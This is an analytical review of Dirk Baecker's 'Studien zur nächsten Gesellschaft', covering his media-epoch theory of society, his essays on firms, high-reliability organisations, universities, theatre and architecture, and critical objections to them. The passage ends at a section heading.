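# Dirk Baecker's "Studien zur nächsten Gesellschaft" (2007): argument, essays and reception

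## The argument: a new medium of communication brings a new society

*Studien zur nächsten Gesellschaft* ("Studies on the Next Society", 2007) is a collection of eleven essays by the German sociologist Dirk Baecker. He studied under Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), the best-known German systems theorist, and worked on the English translation of Luhmann's *Social Systems*. Baecker writes about organisations, the economy and culture. He was professor of cultural theory at Zeppelin University in Friedrichshafen when Suhrkamp published the essays.

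The essays share the conjecture that the computer will change society as deeply as language, writing and printing did. In Baecker's account, language gave rise to tribal society, writing to the high cultures of antiquity, and printing to modern society. He calls the society now forming in response to the computer the "next society". He looks for it in firms, work, universities, theatre, buildings, images and families, assuming that every society has some version of each and that the differences between versions are instructive. He says he wants to try out a theory rather than write a universal history, and admits that historical accuracy suffers. For example, he dates the beginnings of language to four million years ago, while most estimates go back no more than a few hundred thousand years.

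### Communication and functional differentiation

In Luhmann's sociology, a society consists of communications, not people. Thoughts belong to consciousness, a separate system. Rudolf Stichweh explains in *Niklas Luhmann* that Luhmann took this separation from the philosopher Edmund Husserl and made it stricter than anyone had before. Luhmann also took from Husserl his idea of meaning as a selection that keeps the unchosen possibilities in memory. Someone who accepts an invitation, for example, still knows that they could have refused. "Surplus meaning", the central term in Baecker's argument, therefore refers to a surplus of possibilities, not an excess of data.

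Communication requires three selections, which Marco Toledo Bastos (2013), in *A cultural form for the technological society*, lists as information, message and understanding. If a colleague leaves a note that the meeting starts at three, the time is the information, her decision to leave the note is the message, and understanding happens when the reader tells the two apart. The reader can then doubt the time, or believe it and wonder why she wrote. Bastos's example is someone who rejects the idea of God because the priest is too worldly. People find their grounds for accepting or refusing a communication in this gap between what someone communicates and who does so, and Baecker thinks the computer closes it off.

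*Functional differentiation* is Luhmann's description of modern society. Politics, the economy, law, science, art, religion and education each handle communication from their own point of view, and none of them directs the rest. A poisoned river is a question of liability in court, of cost in the firm and of measurement in the laboratory. Stichweh notes Luhmann's gloomy conclusion about the environment, that a society which splits up every problem this way may never act together on one. In *Die Beratung der Gesellschaft*, a 2005 lecture that went through the same argument, Baecker said that modern society sorts communications rather than sorting people by rank, as ancient societies did, and can therefore leave people free to cultivate their individuality.

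### From surplus meaning to a new society

Baecker argues that a new *dissemination medium* (a means of spreading communication) makes more communication possible than a society can handle at first. Writing brings messages from people who are not in the room, and printing brings rival books on the same subject. People must accept, ignore or reject these offers. But the society's *structural form* (the way it is ordered, for instance by status) and its *cultural form* (the idea its members use to select from surplus meaning and reject the rest) developed around an older medium and are inadequate for the new one. He concludes that either both forms change or the new medium stays marginal.

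In the 2005 lecture Baecker stresses that the thesis concerns problems of communication, not the powers of machines, so it is not quite technological determinism. A society may even adopt a medium for reasons that have little to do with the medium's later success. He calls the introduction of each new medium a "catastrophe" in the sense of the mathematician René Thom, a jump after which the society has to carry on at a different level or not at all. He also expects a cultural form not only to filter but to let people refuse an offer of meaning while remembering that they might accept it on another occasion.

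The evidence that a society must either adapt to a new medium or leave it marginal is thin. Every medium in the series succeeded, and Baecker's preface contains no case of one that stayed marginal because a society failed to adapt. Without such a case, it is hard to tell whether the cultural change was a condition of the medium's success or simply came after it. Movable type in eleventh-century China, some four hundred years before Gutenberg, would have been an obvious case to examine.

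Most of this comes from a few pages of Luhmann's *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft* (1997), from page 405 on, which Baecker calls among the most speculative in that book. Bastos, who reconstructs the passage in English, adds that Luhmann ignored computers in most of his work. Luhmann supplied the ideas of a surplus of meaning and of cultural forms that deal with it, and he suggested a form that might do so for the computer. He also meant the idea to cover media such as money, power, truth and love, but he worked it out only for dissemination media, and Baecker limits himself to these too. Baecker ranks language equally with Luhmann's three catastrophes (writing, printing and the computer) and gives it a society of its own. He also says more than Luhmann about what structure the next society might have, and he applies the scheme to theatres and family homes.

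The term "next society" comes from Peter Drucker, the Austrian-born writer on management, who used it in *The next society* (2001), the lead article of a survey for *The Economist*. According to Baecker, Drucker meant the society that begins to react to the computer, but this reading gives the computer more weight than Drucker did. Drucker called the ageing of the population, with the shrinking of the younger generation, the dominant factor in the next society, and information technology "only one of many new features". At the end of the full survey, reprinted in *CFO* as *The Next Society*, he wrote that the society of 2030 would "not be dominated or even shaped by information technology".

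Drucker expected the main effects of the information revolution to lie ahead, including new institutions, theories, ideologies and problems, a list that Baecker repeats almost word for word. But Drucker compared the revolution to the steam engine and the railway. The comparison with writing and printing comes from Luhmann, so Drucker cannot be cited as an authority for the essays' thesis.

The table below sets out the four societies. A dagger marks wording from *Stadtluft macht frei* (2009), a later article in which Baecker applied the scheme to cities.

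| Society | Medium | Surplus | Structural form | Cultural form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tribal | language | reference† | tribes, as like units side by side | the shaman's magic of boundaries; later simply "boundary"† |
| Ancient | writing | symbols | hierarchy of status; strata† | purpose (*telos*) |
| Modern | printing | critique | order by function | restless equilibrium |
| Next | computer | control | control projects; networks† | Spencer-Brown's "form", as the best candidate so far |

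Most of the tribal row comes from the later article. Words have no natural connection to the things they name, so speakers can use any sound for anything, and somebody has to settle usage. Baecker supposes that tribes arose to do this by convention, and that a tribe's members knew from its boundaries who could speak with whom, when and about what. He adds that language at first made communication harder. The bottom right cell is the least settled, and in a 2023 talk, *Zum Umgang mit Komplexität in der Systemtheorie*, he put "complexity" there.

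### Purpose, equilibrium and form

Writing separates words from the person who speaks them. Baecker remarks in the 2005 lecture that a written claim is cold, that nobody can look its author in the eye, and that it undermines whoever has authority in the situation. With receipts and bills kept at home, a Greek household could plan in ways that men talking openly with one another could no longer supervise. On this account, Aristotle responded with a test that anyone can apply to any offer of meaning, which is to ask what end it pursues and whether the means suit that end. One may reject whatever fails the test. Magic failed it, and Baecker connects this with Max Weber's "disenchantment of the world", the long advance of reckoning in means and ends. Purpose in the ancient sense meant more than usefulness, since a thing had its *telos* when it stood in its proper place, in accord with the soul,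 the city and the cosmos. Greek life was not this orderly, and Baecker does not claim it was, but the norm gave people a standard by which to judge the disorder.

Printing ruined the test because people could now compare books, banknotes, court judgments, school reports and newspapers and draw conclusions that no author had intended. Stated purposes turned out to contradict one another. The essayist Michel de Montaigne admired every opinion he read in the ancients, even though the opinions clashed, and wondered how feeble his own must be.

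In Baecker's reading, René Descartes stopped treating this unrest as a threat. "I think, therefore I am" holds whatever a person thinks and however uncertain they are of it, so they can change opinions and roles and remain someone throughout. Until he had found his method of certain knowledge, Descartes gave himself provisional rules, including to stick to a decision even when it was doubtful and to change his wishes rather than the order of the world. Baecker calls the result a restless or dynamic equilibrium, meaning a balance maintained through movement.

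Baecker finds the same pattern in the function systems. In the economy, each investment raises the question of whether further investments remain possible, and in science, each hypothesis raises the question of whether research can go on. Critics find errors, others correct them, and the corrections disturb the balance again. Descartes scholars may object that certainty was Descartes's whole aim. Baecker's partial answer is that thinkers such as Aristotle and Descartes were working on other problems, and that their ideas only later proved useful in everyday life. This protects his sociology from objections about what the texts originally meant, but it also means that the texts cannot by themselves confirm what he says about their societies.

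The candidate for the computer is the idea of form in *Laws of Form* (1969) by the English mathematician George Spencer-Brown. A form here is a distinction with two sides. A circle drawn on a blank sheet, for example, creates an inside, an outside and a line between them. Baecker counts the space of possibilities that these three produce together as a fourth element. Spencer-Brown builds a calculus from a single sign, the mark, and two rules. Two marks next to each other equal one mark, and a mark inside another mark equals nothing, that is, blank paper. Blank paper is therefore a legitimate result, and one can calculate with it. This attracts Baecker because it suggests a way of working with something definite while still including the indefinite, without treating it as an objection.

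A hotel search illustrates this, though the example is not Baecker's. A traveller types in "Lisbon, two nights" and gets twenty names. These names are the marked side, while the hotels that do not appear and the reasons for the ranking are on the unmarked side. A follower of Aristotle would ask what purpose the list serves, and a critical reader of the age of print would collect other lists and correct this one against them. The traveller who treats the list as a form books the third hotel, aware that the list is a selection from something she cannot survey. If the hotel is full, she changes the search rather than declaring the list false. The new search draws a new distinction, so the new list also has an unmarked side.

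The mathematics illustrates the argument more than it proves it. In Spencer-Brown's calculus, the blank is one of exactly two values and is fully determinate, whereas the outside that interests Baecker is whatever nobody has determined. Baecker himself is cautious and writes that we do not know whether anyone has yet developed the cultural form that the computer requires.

### Why the computer and not television

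If new media bring new societies, it seems film and television should have brought one too. Baecker grants that their effects are dramatic. Recorded sound and moving pictures turn communication into something people perceive, which is hard to counter with direct argument or critical reading. Viewers are either captivated or reject it entirely. He observes that people can easily say no to a text but not to a picture.

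The computer poses a further problem because its users see numbers and texts on a screen without knowing who produced them, where, how or to what end. Those questions worked for writing and print. Even an anonymous pamphlet was written with some aim, which a shrewd reader could guess. With the computer, Baecker thinks, users can only decide whether they can do something with the information here and now. In *Communication with Computers* (2007), a paper in English, he draws on Luhmann to explain the difference. The computer separates the entry of data from their retrieval, with calculations in between that no user can follow. The person who enters the data does not know what someone else will get out, so nobody composed the result as a message and nobody's intention can account for it. Luhmann spoke of an "invisible machine", and the nearest precedent Baecker offers is the dealings of traditional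 societies with spirits and gods.

Baecker wavers on whether the computer itself communicates. In the 2005 lecture he denied it, saying that computers only "calculate along" and so alter results on which people then have to build. In the 2007 preface he writes that the computer, now equipped with memory, is beginning to take part in communication as only humans had done before. The weaker version is enough for his argument, which requires only that people act on results without being able to trace how they were produced.

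### Control, neighbours and next steps

Baecker attributes a *surplus of control* to the computer, a term he defines most clearly in the article on cities. Computers store, link and evaluate data faster than thought or conversation can, and they do so under the control of their own programs, which we can neither see through nor control in turn. Yet we have to use what they produce. "Control" here refers to the working of these programs rather than to surveillance or strict management. Baecker names securities traders at their Reuters screens, doctors with diagnostic equipment and engineers with design software as people who already know this surplus well. To users it may feel like a loss of control, but the term fits the earlier surpluses: antiquity had more symbols than it could place, modernity had more critique than it could answer, and now there is more control at work than anyone can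 oversee.

The units of the next society are *control projects*. A control project links elements of different kinds (persons and organisations, stories, techniques, places) whose identities are fragile, so that the links can harden when necessary and dissolve again. Baecker's model is the work of art, which establishes itself by showing how it copes with circumstances it does not govern. He suspects that new firms, love affairs, political movements and church schisms will follow the same plan. Each refers back to itself to continue, and each must deal with surroundings that remain opaque to it. They complement and obstruct one another, and are not ordered by status or function.

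From this he derives two features of the next society. The first is an order in time. "Modern" comes from *modus*, a manner or passing state, and modern society could understand itself as a balance among such states. "Next" may describe a society whose members look for a next step, take it, and glance around from there. This idea follows fairly directly from his account of the screen. If nobody can establish where a result came from, a long plan built on it is unsafe, but a single step is still possible. In the 2005 lecture Baecker borrows a fitting set of rules from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby: watch what happens, not why; collect only the information the present job needs; and do not assume the system will stay the same.

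Baecker concedes that modern society was already an order in time, and he sees the order of neighbours, which he calls "ecological", as the more radical change. In this order, different kinds of units live next to one another without a prearranged fit or an overall meaning. The next society may remind observers of tribes, which also lived side by side, but tribes were all of one kind and control projects are not. Two years later, he blurred the contrast with modern society when he wrote in the article on cities that its unity, too, can only be thought of ecologically, as reliable relations between neighbours with no system above them. If that is right, both societies lack an overall order, and the remaining difference is the mixed make-up of the next society's units, since a control project ties together things that modern society would have assigned to separate systems.

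### Older forms persist

None of the four societies disappears when another begins. People who use computers still print, write by hand and talk, and in Baecker's view being able to look things up does not make talking easier. The media form layers, which is why he calls his essays a contribution to an archaeology of society. Cities show these layers particularly well. People also still need the older cultural forms for the older kinds of surplus. Even in tribal societies, which had language, strangers practised "silent trade", in which one side left goods at an agreed place and withdrew, and the other came later and left something in exchange.

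Conflict arises when people apply a cultural form to a surplus it did not develop with. Baecker speaks of culture wars, some peaceful and some violent, and explains fundamentalism in these terms. A fundamentalist holds on to Aristotle's idea that everything has its proper place and insists on applying it to conditions that change too fast for it. Conversely, the forms of modern and next society overwhelm societies accustomed only to speech and writing, until everyone there is disoriented. Baecker still held this view in the 2023 talk, where he described purpose and equilibrium as "still among us", serving a longing for simpler descriptions.

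The layering makes the theory more believable as history but much harder to test. A firm that plans by ends and means might be evidence against the next society or an older layer within it, and Baecker offers no rule for deciding which. He admits that he pays these collisions too little attention. He also doesn't expect a quick answer, pointing out that after the introduction of writing and of printing, it took centuries before anyone understood what had happened. In the 2005 lecture, when computers had existed for sixty or seventy years, he conceded that it was not yet clear how society's structures were responding.

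## The essays on firms, organisation and work

Baecker first looks for society's response to the computer in the firm. His essay "Innovative Unternehmen" ("Innovative Firms") dates from 2004, when it was subtitled "a scenario", according to his list of publications, *Schriftenverzeichnis* (Baecker, 2023). It appeared in *Made in Germany* (Hoffmann & Campe, 2004), a volume on innovation policy by politicians, executives and academics, with a foreword by Chancellor Gerhard Schröder. Its remarks on machines therefore concern the machines of 2004.

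Baecker writes that firms in the next society will be challenged by the computer, the human being and society. None of these challenges is new, but he expects all three to intensify until every form of business organisation now considered rational and efficient looks out of date. The computer gives firms results that nobody can trace to their origin, so firms need another way of calculating. People are a challenge because, he thinks, they can calculate in this other way, although firms have never valued them for it.

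*Observing the Next Organisation* (Reichel, 2008), an early application of the book to management, shows the challenge from society most clearly. Reichel expects that firms will have to take in social pressures and motives that are not economic, while still making money and paying wages and taxes. He calls this a paradox and leaves its solution to "the future art of management".

### What cost and benefit leave out

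Baecker credits the German economist Erich Gutenberg (1897–1984) with a stroke of genius. Gutenberg distinguished the works, with its people, machines and procedures, from the economy, and then proposed to run the works by economic means. According to Baecker's 2003 collection *Organisation und Management*, management applies an economic calculus to something that is not economic by nature. He does not object to this, but he wants the people who do it to be aware of it.

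Inside an organisation, no other argument is as effective as cost and benefit at justifying a decision or stopping a project. Churches, universities, armies, courts and hospitals rely instead on the ideologies of their professions, which in Baecker's view are precise about content but make it hard to begin and end things. Doctors, for example, can explain what good treatment is, but they can't use that knowledge to decide when to close a ward.

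To compare costs with benefits, a manager has to list the options and their consequences and put a figure on each, so anything nobody has thought of counts as zero. Probabilities do not help, because they too apply only to what is on the list. Baecker complains that business economics habitually excludes the indefinite, whereas a firm that acts on untraceable results has to include it. Such a firm needs a new *Rechner*, a German word for a computer that can also mean anyone or anything that calculates. The new *Rechner* would keep what the firm knows next to what it does not know.

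Economists have addressed this problem. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty and attributed profit to uncertainty. Firms also hold reserves and pay for the right to back out of contracts. Baecker concedes part of this when he writes that business economics could still learn to calculate with the unknown, and might begin by considering how much calculation prices already contain. For example, a manufacturer who pays more for copper is reacting to strikes and mine closures she may never have heard of. Baecker's complaint is strongest where no price exists yet, as with a new product or an untried use of computers.

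### One decision under three tests

Reichel's example of a carmaker under pressure over climate change can show how purpose, equilibrium and form differ in practice, although he does not apply the three tests to it himself. Suppose the board must decide whether to develop a more economical engine.

In the test of purpose, the board asks what the company is for and whether the engine is a suitable means. Reichel says a car company's goal is individual mobility in a vehicle the customer owns. The engine serves this goal, but so would a lighter body or a battery. Baecker remarks that business economists stress the question of ends and means mainly to reassure the firm and outsiders, although everyone knows that no strategy follows from it.

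Under the test of equilibrium, the staff compare sales forecasts, rivals' models, fuel prices and draft regulations, and the board asks whether the investment will leave the company able to invest again. The company then builds the engine, watches the market and corrects the plan. Reichel calls this using the economy as a calculator, because it translates climate change into costs and benefits. He also points to the "rebound effect". If driving becomes cheaper, people may drive more, and the pressure on the company returns.

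Under the test of form, the board treats "an efficient car that the customer owns" as the marked side of a distinction and tries to stay open to what that description leaves out, including people who would rather share a car or take a train, and possibilities that nobody on the board can name. Reichel imagines that such a company would publish its designs for anyone to use, let a network of outsiders develop them and leave production to a specialist. Later it might sell a choice between means of transport, and even the goal could change along the way.

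The board might approve the same engine under all three tests. This is a difficulty for Baecker, because a cultural form is supposed to let people reject offers of meaning. The board can use purpose to reject unsuitable means and equilibrium to reject ruinous investments, but it is less clear what it can use form to reject. The best answer may be a plan that the company cannot reverse, or one that gives it no way of noticing what it overlooked. That would be a usable rule, though an engineer or a cautious investor could have reached it without Spencer-Brown. Reichel admits that practice offers little support for his own pictures.

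### High-reliability organisations

Baecker predicts that people will design and run the innovative firm according to social psychology instead of business economics. His model is the *high-reliability organisation*, which does dangerous work with far fewer accidents than one would expect. The organisation researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe it in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), with examples from aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and intensive care units.

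Weick and Sutcliffe find five habits in such organisations. People treat small slips as possible signs of a larger problem, and they distrust easy explanations. They watch how the work is actually going, even when it departs from the plan. Because some errors will happen anyway, they practise recovering from them. In an emergency, the decision passes to whoever knows most about the problem, even if that person is junior.

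One of their cases took place on the carrier *Carl Vinson*. A seaman noticed that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could suck it in, and reported it. His superiors diverted every aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew had found the tool. The next day they commended him at a ceremony on deck. A seaman weighing what he personally stood to gain or lose might well have kept quiet. This one spoke up in a crew that rewarded people for reporting bad news, an expectation a manager creates by how she responds to the first report. Baecker has this kind of knowledge in mind when he gives social psychology the leading role.

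He argues that questions about prices and profits do not help anyone coordinate a flight deck or keep a control-room crew alert. Only "the *Rechner* human being" can do that, because people perceive, communicate and can learn, and can at the same time observe and describe the conditions under which they work. In the 2011 collection *Organisation und Störung*, Baecker generalises the idea. An organisation keeps order by anticipating disturbances in its routines, so if nothing disturbs it from outside, it has to disturb itself, for example with a fire drill.

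The carrier has serious limits as a model for innovation, though. Its crew has an unusually clear purpose, to launch and land aircraft safely, and a navy pays for the spare people and the diverted flights. Innovative firms often have to work out their purpose, and they learn from failures that are cheap enough to repeat. They can also go bankrupt. Weick and Sutcliffe's cases show how people can deal with the unknown while the goal stays fixed, but Baecker needs a firm that can do so while its goal is also open.

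### Organisation and work in four societies

"Epochen der Organisation" ("Epochs of Organisation") also appeared in 2007 in the first issue of *Revue für Postheroisches Management*. Baecker wrote "Arbeiten ist gefährlich" ("Working Is Dangerous") for the book. He needs a broad concept of organisation to find it in all four societies. Luhmann tied formal organisation to membership. People decide to become members, accept a set of rules when they do, and can leave again. By that standard a tribe is not an organisation, because people do not become members by deciding to join.

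Applying the preface's scheme, a tribal hunting party would depend on who belongs together and who may speak to whom. In an ancient household or temple, rank would determine who gives orders, and the head would set the goals. Baecker himself says more about the modern case. The world after printing looks to him as if everything were measured against a library with its books shelved by subject. A firm with separate departments for purchasing, production and sales follows the same pattern, and it turns the unrest from its files, investment plans and market reports into a calculation of how to continue.

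The closest parallel to the move to the next society is in a later text, *Normen der Agilität in Parsons' AGIL-Schema*, where Baecker (2021) describes a decades-long shift from the "silo organisation" to the network organisation. He sees the latest expression of this shift in agile management, in which small teams work in short cycles and revise their plans as they go. "Network" here means a process in which people, institutions, ideologies and stories each try to control what the others are, a description of Baecker's that Plönges cites in *Eine neue Kunst für eine neue Gesellschaft?*. For example, a supplier that persuades a carmaker to call it a "development partner" also changes the carmaker, which now has to share its plans.

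Reichel takes a formula for the next organisation from Baecker's book. The formula places organising in the context of interaction, meaning communication among people who are present, and places both in the context of society. It also contains a "re-entry", Spencer-Brown's term for a distinction that reappears inside itself. For example, when staff meet to discuss what their firm is and where it ends, they draw the line between firm and society again inside the firm, and they may move it.

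Reichel concludes that the next organisation cannot rely on fixed membership and needs motivation to complement it. His evidence is the web browser Firefox and the encyclopaedia Wikipedia, whose contributors join because the task attracts them. He wrote in 2008 that Wikipedia had hit the German encyclopaedia *Brockhaus* so hard that its 21st printed edition would be the last. The examples show that volunteers can defeat a two-century-old business, but Firefox also had paid developers, and a foundation with a budget supported Wikipedia. Reichel noted that it was still unclear whether the model would work for makers of physical goods.

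The preface and the essay on firms briefly discuss work. Baecker calls antiquity a slave-holding society, in which status decided who had to work. Since the beginning of the modern age, he writes, people have appreciated the human *Rechner* only by reducing it to labour power or elevating it to a potential for self-realisation. A factory owner who buys hours does the first, and a human-resources department that promises personal growth does the second. Neither pays attention to workers noticing something about their own work and telling others, as the seaman on the *Carl Vinson* did. In the next society this would become the core of the job. The contrast is illuminating but too neat, since craftsmen and nurses have long earned respect for this sort of attention.

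### People and machines

To support his case for the human *Rechner*, Baecker writes that cognitive science is discovering that people can already do what we can "noch lange nicht" teach machines and computers. The German phrase can mean that we are nowhere near it, or that it will take a long time yet. The claim was sound in 2004, but as a forecast it has partly failed.

The failure is clearest in programming, where AI agents now write, test and correct software while a person supervises. Work on a flight deck requires more, since the crew have to notice a missing tool amid noise and moving aircraft and tell others at once.

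Baecker was describing a single being that perceives, communicates, learns and reflects on its own situation all at once, so software agents' success with code does not settle his full claim. It does weaken his inference that managers must use social psychology to run the firm because only people can do these things. If agents can notice and report an error, a manager also has to know how agents behave and how people respond to their reports.

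### Whether organisation is the hard part

Baecker argues that the difficulty with computers lies more in the firm's organisation than in the machine. He writes that firms took up "knowledge management" and learned only gradually, from their own hopes and disappointments, what to expect of computers.

However, this argument is about how fast firms change, while Baecker's claim is about the kind of change they undergo. A firm may take twenty years to absorb a technology and still have departments, budgets and a profit target afterwards.

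To support Baecker's larger prediction, a study would have to show that firms that keep their goals open and reward people for reporting surprises make better use of the same computers than firms that manage by cost and benefit.

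## The essays on education, art and social ties

The other eight essays are about universities, doctoral training, buildings, theatre, pictures, families and what holds a society together. In the preface, Baecker calls most of these things, along with work and organisation, *Einmalerfindungen*, or one-time inventions. The word comes from biology, where it means something that evolved once and that all descendants inherited, such as the genetic code. Baecker concludes that every society has its theatre, university and families, but that their structure and culture differ from one society to another.

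In the 2005 lecture, Baecker applied the word to society. Society's basic mechanism, communication that leads to more communication, stays the same, and only the surface changes from one epoch to the next. So if theatre exists everywhere, a sociologist can hold it constant and see what else changes as the medium shifts from speech to writing to print.

The inference has a gap, because something invented once need not have spread everywhere, and people invented some things more than once. Writing, for example, arose independently in China and Mesoamerica. Repeated invention would suit Baecker's argument better, because it would suggest that every society faces a problem that theatre or the university can solve. But he would then have to name the problem before looking for the institution, or almost any gathering of learned people could count as a university.

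### The university in four societies

"Die nächste Universität" ("The Next University") first appeared in the journal *Lettre International* in summer 2007 as "Kleine Universitäten" ("Small Universities"). Baecker restored that title when he reprinted the essay in his 2023 collection *Wozu Universität?* ("What Is the University For?"). He also wrote about the university in English in "Academic Complexity", published in *twentyforty* (2020), a volume of utopias for the year 2040 from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet. There he describes the university as a place that keeps knowledge productive by cultivating doubt. Its members learn to ask critical and curious questions, and anyone who wants "secure and certain knowledge" has to look elsewhere. He finds it paradoxical that scholars keep their distance from the world yet produce the engineering, medicine and law that change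 it.

No tribe had a university in the usual sense, and the nearest equivalent is the way people who had only speech looked after what they knew. In the 2005 lecture, Baecker says that secrets, taboos and rituals taught them when to speak and when to keep silent. The teaching chart *Medienepochen der Gesellschaft*, which draws on the essays and on a later book of his, describes the tribal cultural form as "boundary". An initiation fits this description because elders tell a story to those they have admitted, and nobody else may ask about it. But questioning is central to Baecker's idea of a university, and an initiation restricts it, so this first case is hard to recognise as the same institution.

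Writing allowed people to examine a claim apart from the person who made it. In the essay for HIIG, Baecker traces the university back to Plato's Academy, where seeking the truth meant removing opinion from knowledge. Later scholars also inherited the Academy's fondness for talking face to face. Medieval schools then divided the liberal arts into those that dealt with communication (grammar, rhetoric and dialectic) and those that dealt with the external world (arithmetic, geometry, astronomy and music).

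In the lecture, Baecker says that monks revered their books and compared them only in secret. After the invention of printing, university scholars compared and criticised books so systematically that they needed hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to recover what the texts meant. The university also separated itself from state and church, because someone who studies and teaches is neither ruling nor ministering. Governments still supervised the faculties of theology, law and medicine closely. Immanuel Kant argued that the lower-ranking philosophical faculty could keep these three in check by continuing to ask what is true. This questioning is a good example of restless equilibrium, since every answer leads to another question. According to Baecker's essay for HIIG, the drawback was that scholars ignored the need to act and dismissed knowledge that seemed unfamiliar.

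Baecker thinks the modern university shuts out the people it has educated. Architects, doctors, lawyers and teachers graduate with methods that assume an object stays the same while someone studies it. In practice, a class reacts to its teacher, and a company changes while the consultant is asking questions. Graduates therefore put aside much of what they learned and cope in other ways. They almost never bring this experience back to the university, except perhaps as a story at an alumni party.

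Baecker takes this diagnosis from Herbert Simon, the American economist and computer scientist, who proposed a "science of design" for such work. In it, people first agree on what would count as a good enough solution and can then compare their judgments against it. For example, two doctors may disagree about the cause of a patient's pain but agree that she should be able to climb the stairs by June.

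The next university would do research of this kind together with practitioners. Baecker mentions one format, the "future council" proposed by political scientists Patrizia Nanz and Claus Leggewie, in which universities and other groups study a situation and discuss what to do. In his formal sketch, every issue before such a council involves bodies, brains, minds, communication and computers, each of which is opaque to the others. When a town discusses its polluted air, for example, the residents' lungs, their fears, the public debate and the traffic model each follow their own course. The council has to coordinate them somehow, and whatever it ignores remains part of the form as its unmarked side. Baecker also requires the university to expose its own interests as much as any other participant.

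However, his recommendations conflict. He wants the university to keep its autonomy and its habit of objecting, but he also recommends agile organisation, which he describes as working only when a client asks for something, and clients seldom ask for objections. Peter Strohschneider, then president of the German Research Foundation, raised a related concern in a 2014 article about "transformative science", the programme on which Baecker draws. He feared that scientists who have to solve society's problems would lose the freedom to ask other questions. Baecker cites the article and wants people to take the debate seriously, but an agile university would need some protected time or money for questions that no client has asked.

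### Small universities and training for science

The essay on universities appeared in *Lettre International* with a subtitle about dense networks in the global struggle for intellectual capacity. Baecker favors density over size, and arithmetic supports him. Among 100 scholars there are 4,950 possible pairs, and each scholar can realistically talk to all 99 colleagues, whereas 5,000 scholars form about 12.5 million pairs, most of which will never meet. A large university therefore has to sort its people into departments, much as a library sorts printed books by subject.

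But a small university can't afford a teaching hospital or a particle detector, and its dense conversations may cover only a few subjects. Baecker also had experience of small universities. idw's *Professor Dr. Dirk Baecker an die Zeppelin Universität berufen* reported that he was moving from Witten/Herdecke to Zeppelin University, both small and private. He told the press service that managers have skills that had received far too little attention in research and teaching. He later made the same complaint about graduates in general.

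Baecker planned "Erziehung zur Wissenschaft" ("Education for Science") for the volume *Wozu Promovieren?* ("Why Take a Doctorate?") and also included it in the 2023 collection. The doctorate is a turning point in his account of the university, because undergraduates look at objects that someone else has placed in front of them, whereas doctoral students in a laboratory help to produce the objects they study. In the essay for HIIG, he compares this to training in a craft. He also insists that nobody can teach by questioning alone, since students must acquire knowledge before they can go beyond it.

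Some of what students learn is also useful outside the university. Baecker lists distinctions between means and ends, problems and solutions, intentions and consequences, talk and action, and what people can and can't influence. A new teacher with an unruly class, for example, can use the last distinction on her first morning.

In *Unter falschem Namen*, Baecker (2023) criticised a planned reform of the German law on fixed-term contracts for researchers. He assumed that the ministry knew how long it takes to qualify as an academic, and suspected that it might want to shift the cost of this training from public budgets to private effort.

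AI has since made it possible to produce a research result without learning much from it. Suppose a conference let authors use AI but required one of them to explain each paper in a video. Baecker thinks universities should teach people to question and defend an argument, which would support such a rule because a finished paper is no longer evidence that its author can do this. The rule would also bring back some of the talk he associates with Plato's Academy, although an author could rehearse the video and nobody could interrupt it. Colleagues at a small university can interrupt each other every day, and this is a better argument for small universities in 2026 than it was in 2007.

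The rule would fit less well with what Baecker says about computers. He expects users to stop asking who produced a result and ask only what they can do with it, but the conference would still want a person who understands the result and can answer for it.

A flood of papers written with AI would not settle the matter either. If the only problem were too many texts to compare, it would be the same surplus that printing created. Evidence of a surplus of control would be results that scientists had to use even though nobody could trace how they were produced.

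### Theatre, pictures and buildings

"Medientheater" ("Media Theatre") and "Bilderzauber" ("The Magic of Pictures") first appeared in the book. "Am Anfang war das Dach" ("In the Beginning Was the Roof") also appeared in 2007 in *build*, a magazine for architects.

Theatre requires performers and spectators who are aware of each other. The following examples, one for each of the four societies, are not Baecker's. In a tribal rite, a mask shows who may speak and who must only watch. Aristotle judged a tragedy by whether its plot served its purpose. Hamlet, who belongs to the age of print, enters reading a book, doubts what a ghost has told him and puts on a play to check it. In a theatre full of cameras and software, the audience may not know who or what is directing a scene.

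Examples that fit the scheme are a little too easy to find. Sophocles's Oedipus would qualify as a modern hero because he compares one witness with another until the truth ruins him, but the play is about two thousand years older than printing. Testing the scheme would require counting how many of all the surviving plays from a period fit it.

Pictures are a harder problem for Baecker's theory because, as he argues elsewhere, people can't say no to them as they can to a text. The "magic" in his title also recalls the shaman, whose cultural form is the oldest of the four. Readers in the age of print gained some distance by comparing reproductions to find the copy. This may not work with a computed portrait, which needs no sitter, camera or original. The viewer is then left asking what to do with the picture now, which is the question Baecker expects of computer users.

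In a separate list of theses, which Plönges quotes, Baecker describes the art of the next society as light and clever. He says it dodges and wins people over with wit, and that its pictures, stories and sounds attack and then deny having done so. A satirical picture that thousands of people share is a good example, because it hurts its target but leaves them with nobody to reply to.

Architecture most easily supports the claim that some inventions exist in every society, since nearly all peoples build shelters. Baecker had written about it since 1990, when he published "Die Dekonstruktion der Schachtel" ("The Deconstruction of the Box"), an essay on inside and outside in architecture. A roof illustrates Spencer-Brown's idea of form better than a closed box does, because it marks off a dry place but leaves the surroundings open. Someone waiting in a bus shelter is inside and can still see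 the street.

People do different things under the roof in different societies. A tribal hut separates members from strangers, and the rooms of an ancient palace follow rank. A modern flat has separate rooms for cooking, washing and sleeping. During a video call from the bedroom, the office and the family are neighbours under one roof, with no rule for which comes first. This comes close to what Baecker means by an ecological order, although people who worked at home before the industrial age would have recognised the situation.

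### Why the artwork is a model

In the preface, Baecker writes that art worked out in advance how control projects would function. A painter's first stroke limits the second, and by the end the picture follows rules that nobody gave her. But she does not control the light in the gallery or the people who will look at the picture.

Baecker extends the model to cases such as love affairs, which show why he finds it attractive. Two lovers can't see into each other's minds, and they have no rank or job description to guide them. They decide what to do next based on what has already happened between them, such as a joke, a quarrel or a promise. A breakaway congregation does something similar when it appeals to the memory of its first meeting while looking for a building and money.

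Baecker presents the computer as the device on which people learn this way of living. But if painters and lovers managed it without computers, the computer did not create the pattern. Baecker could plausibly reply that the computer imposes on everyone a situation that artists had chosen freely, but this gives it a smaller role than the preface suggests. The model also understates the hardship, since a painter can put a failed canvas in the cellar, while the founder of a struggling firm still has to pay her staff.

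### Society, family and relativity

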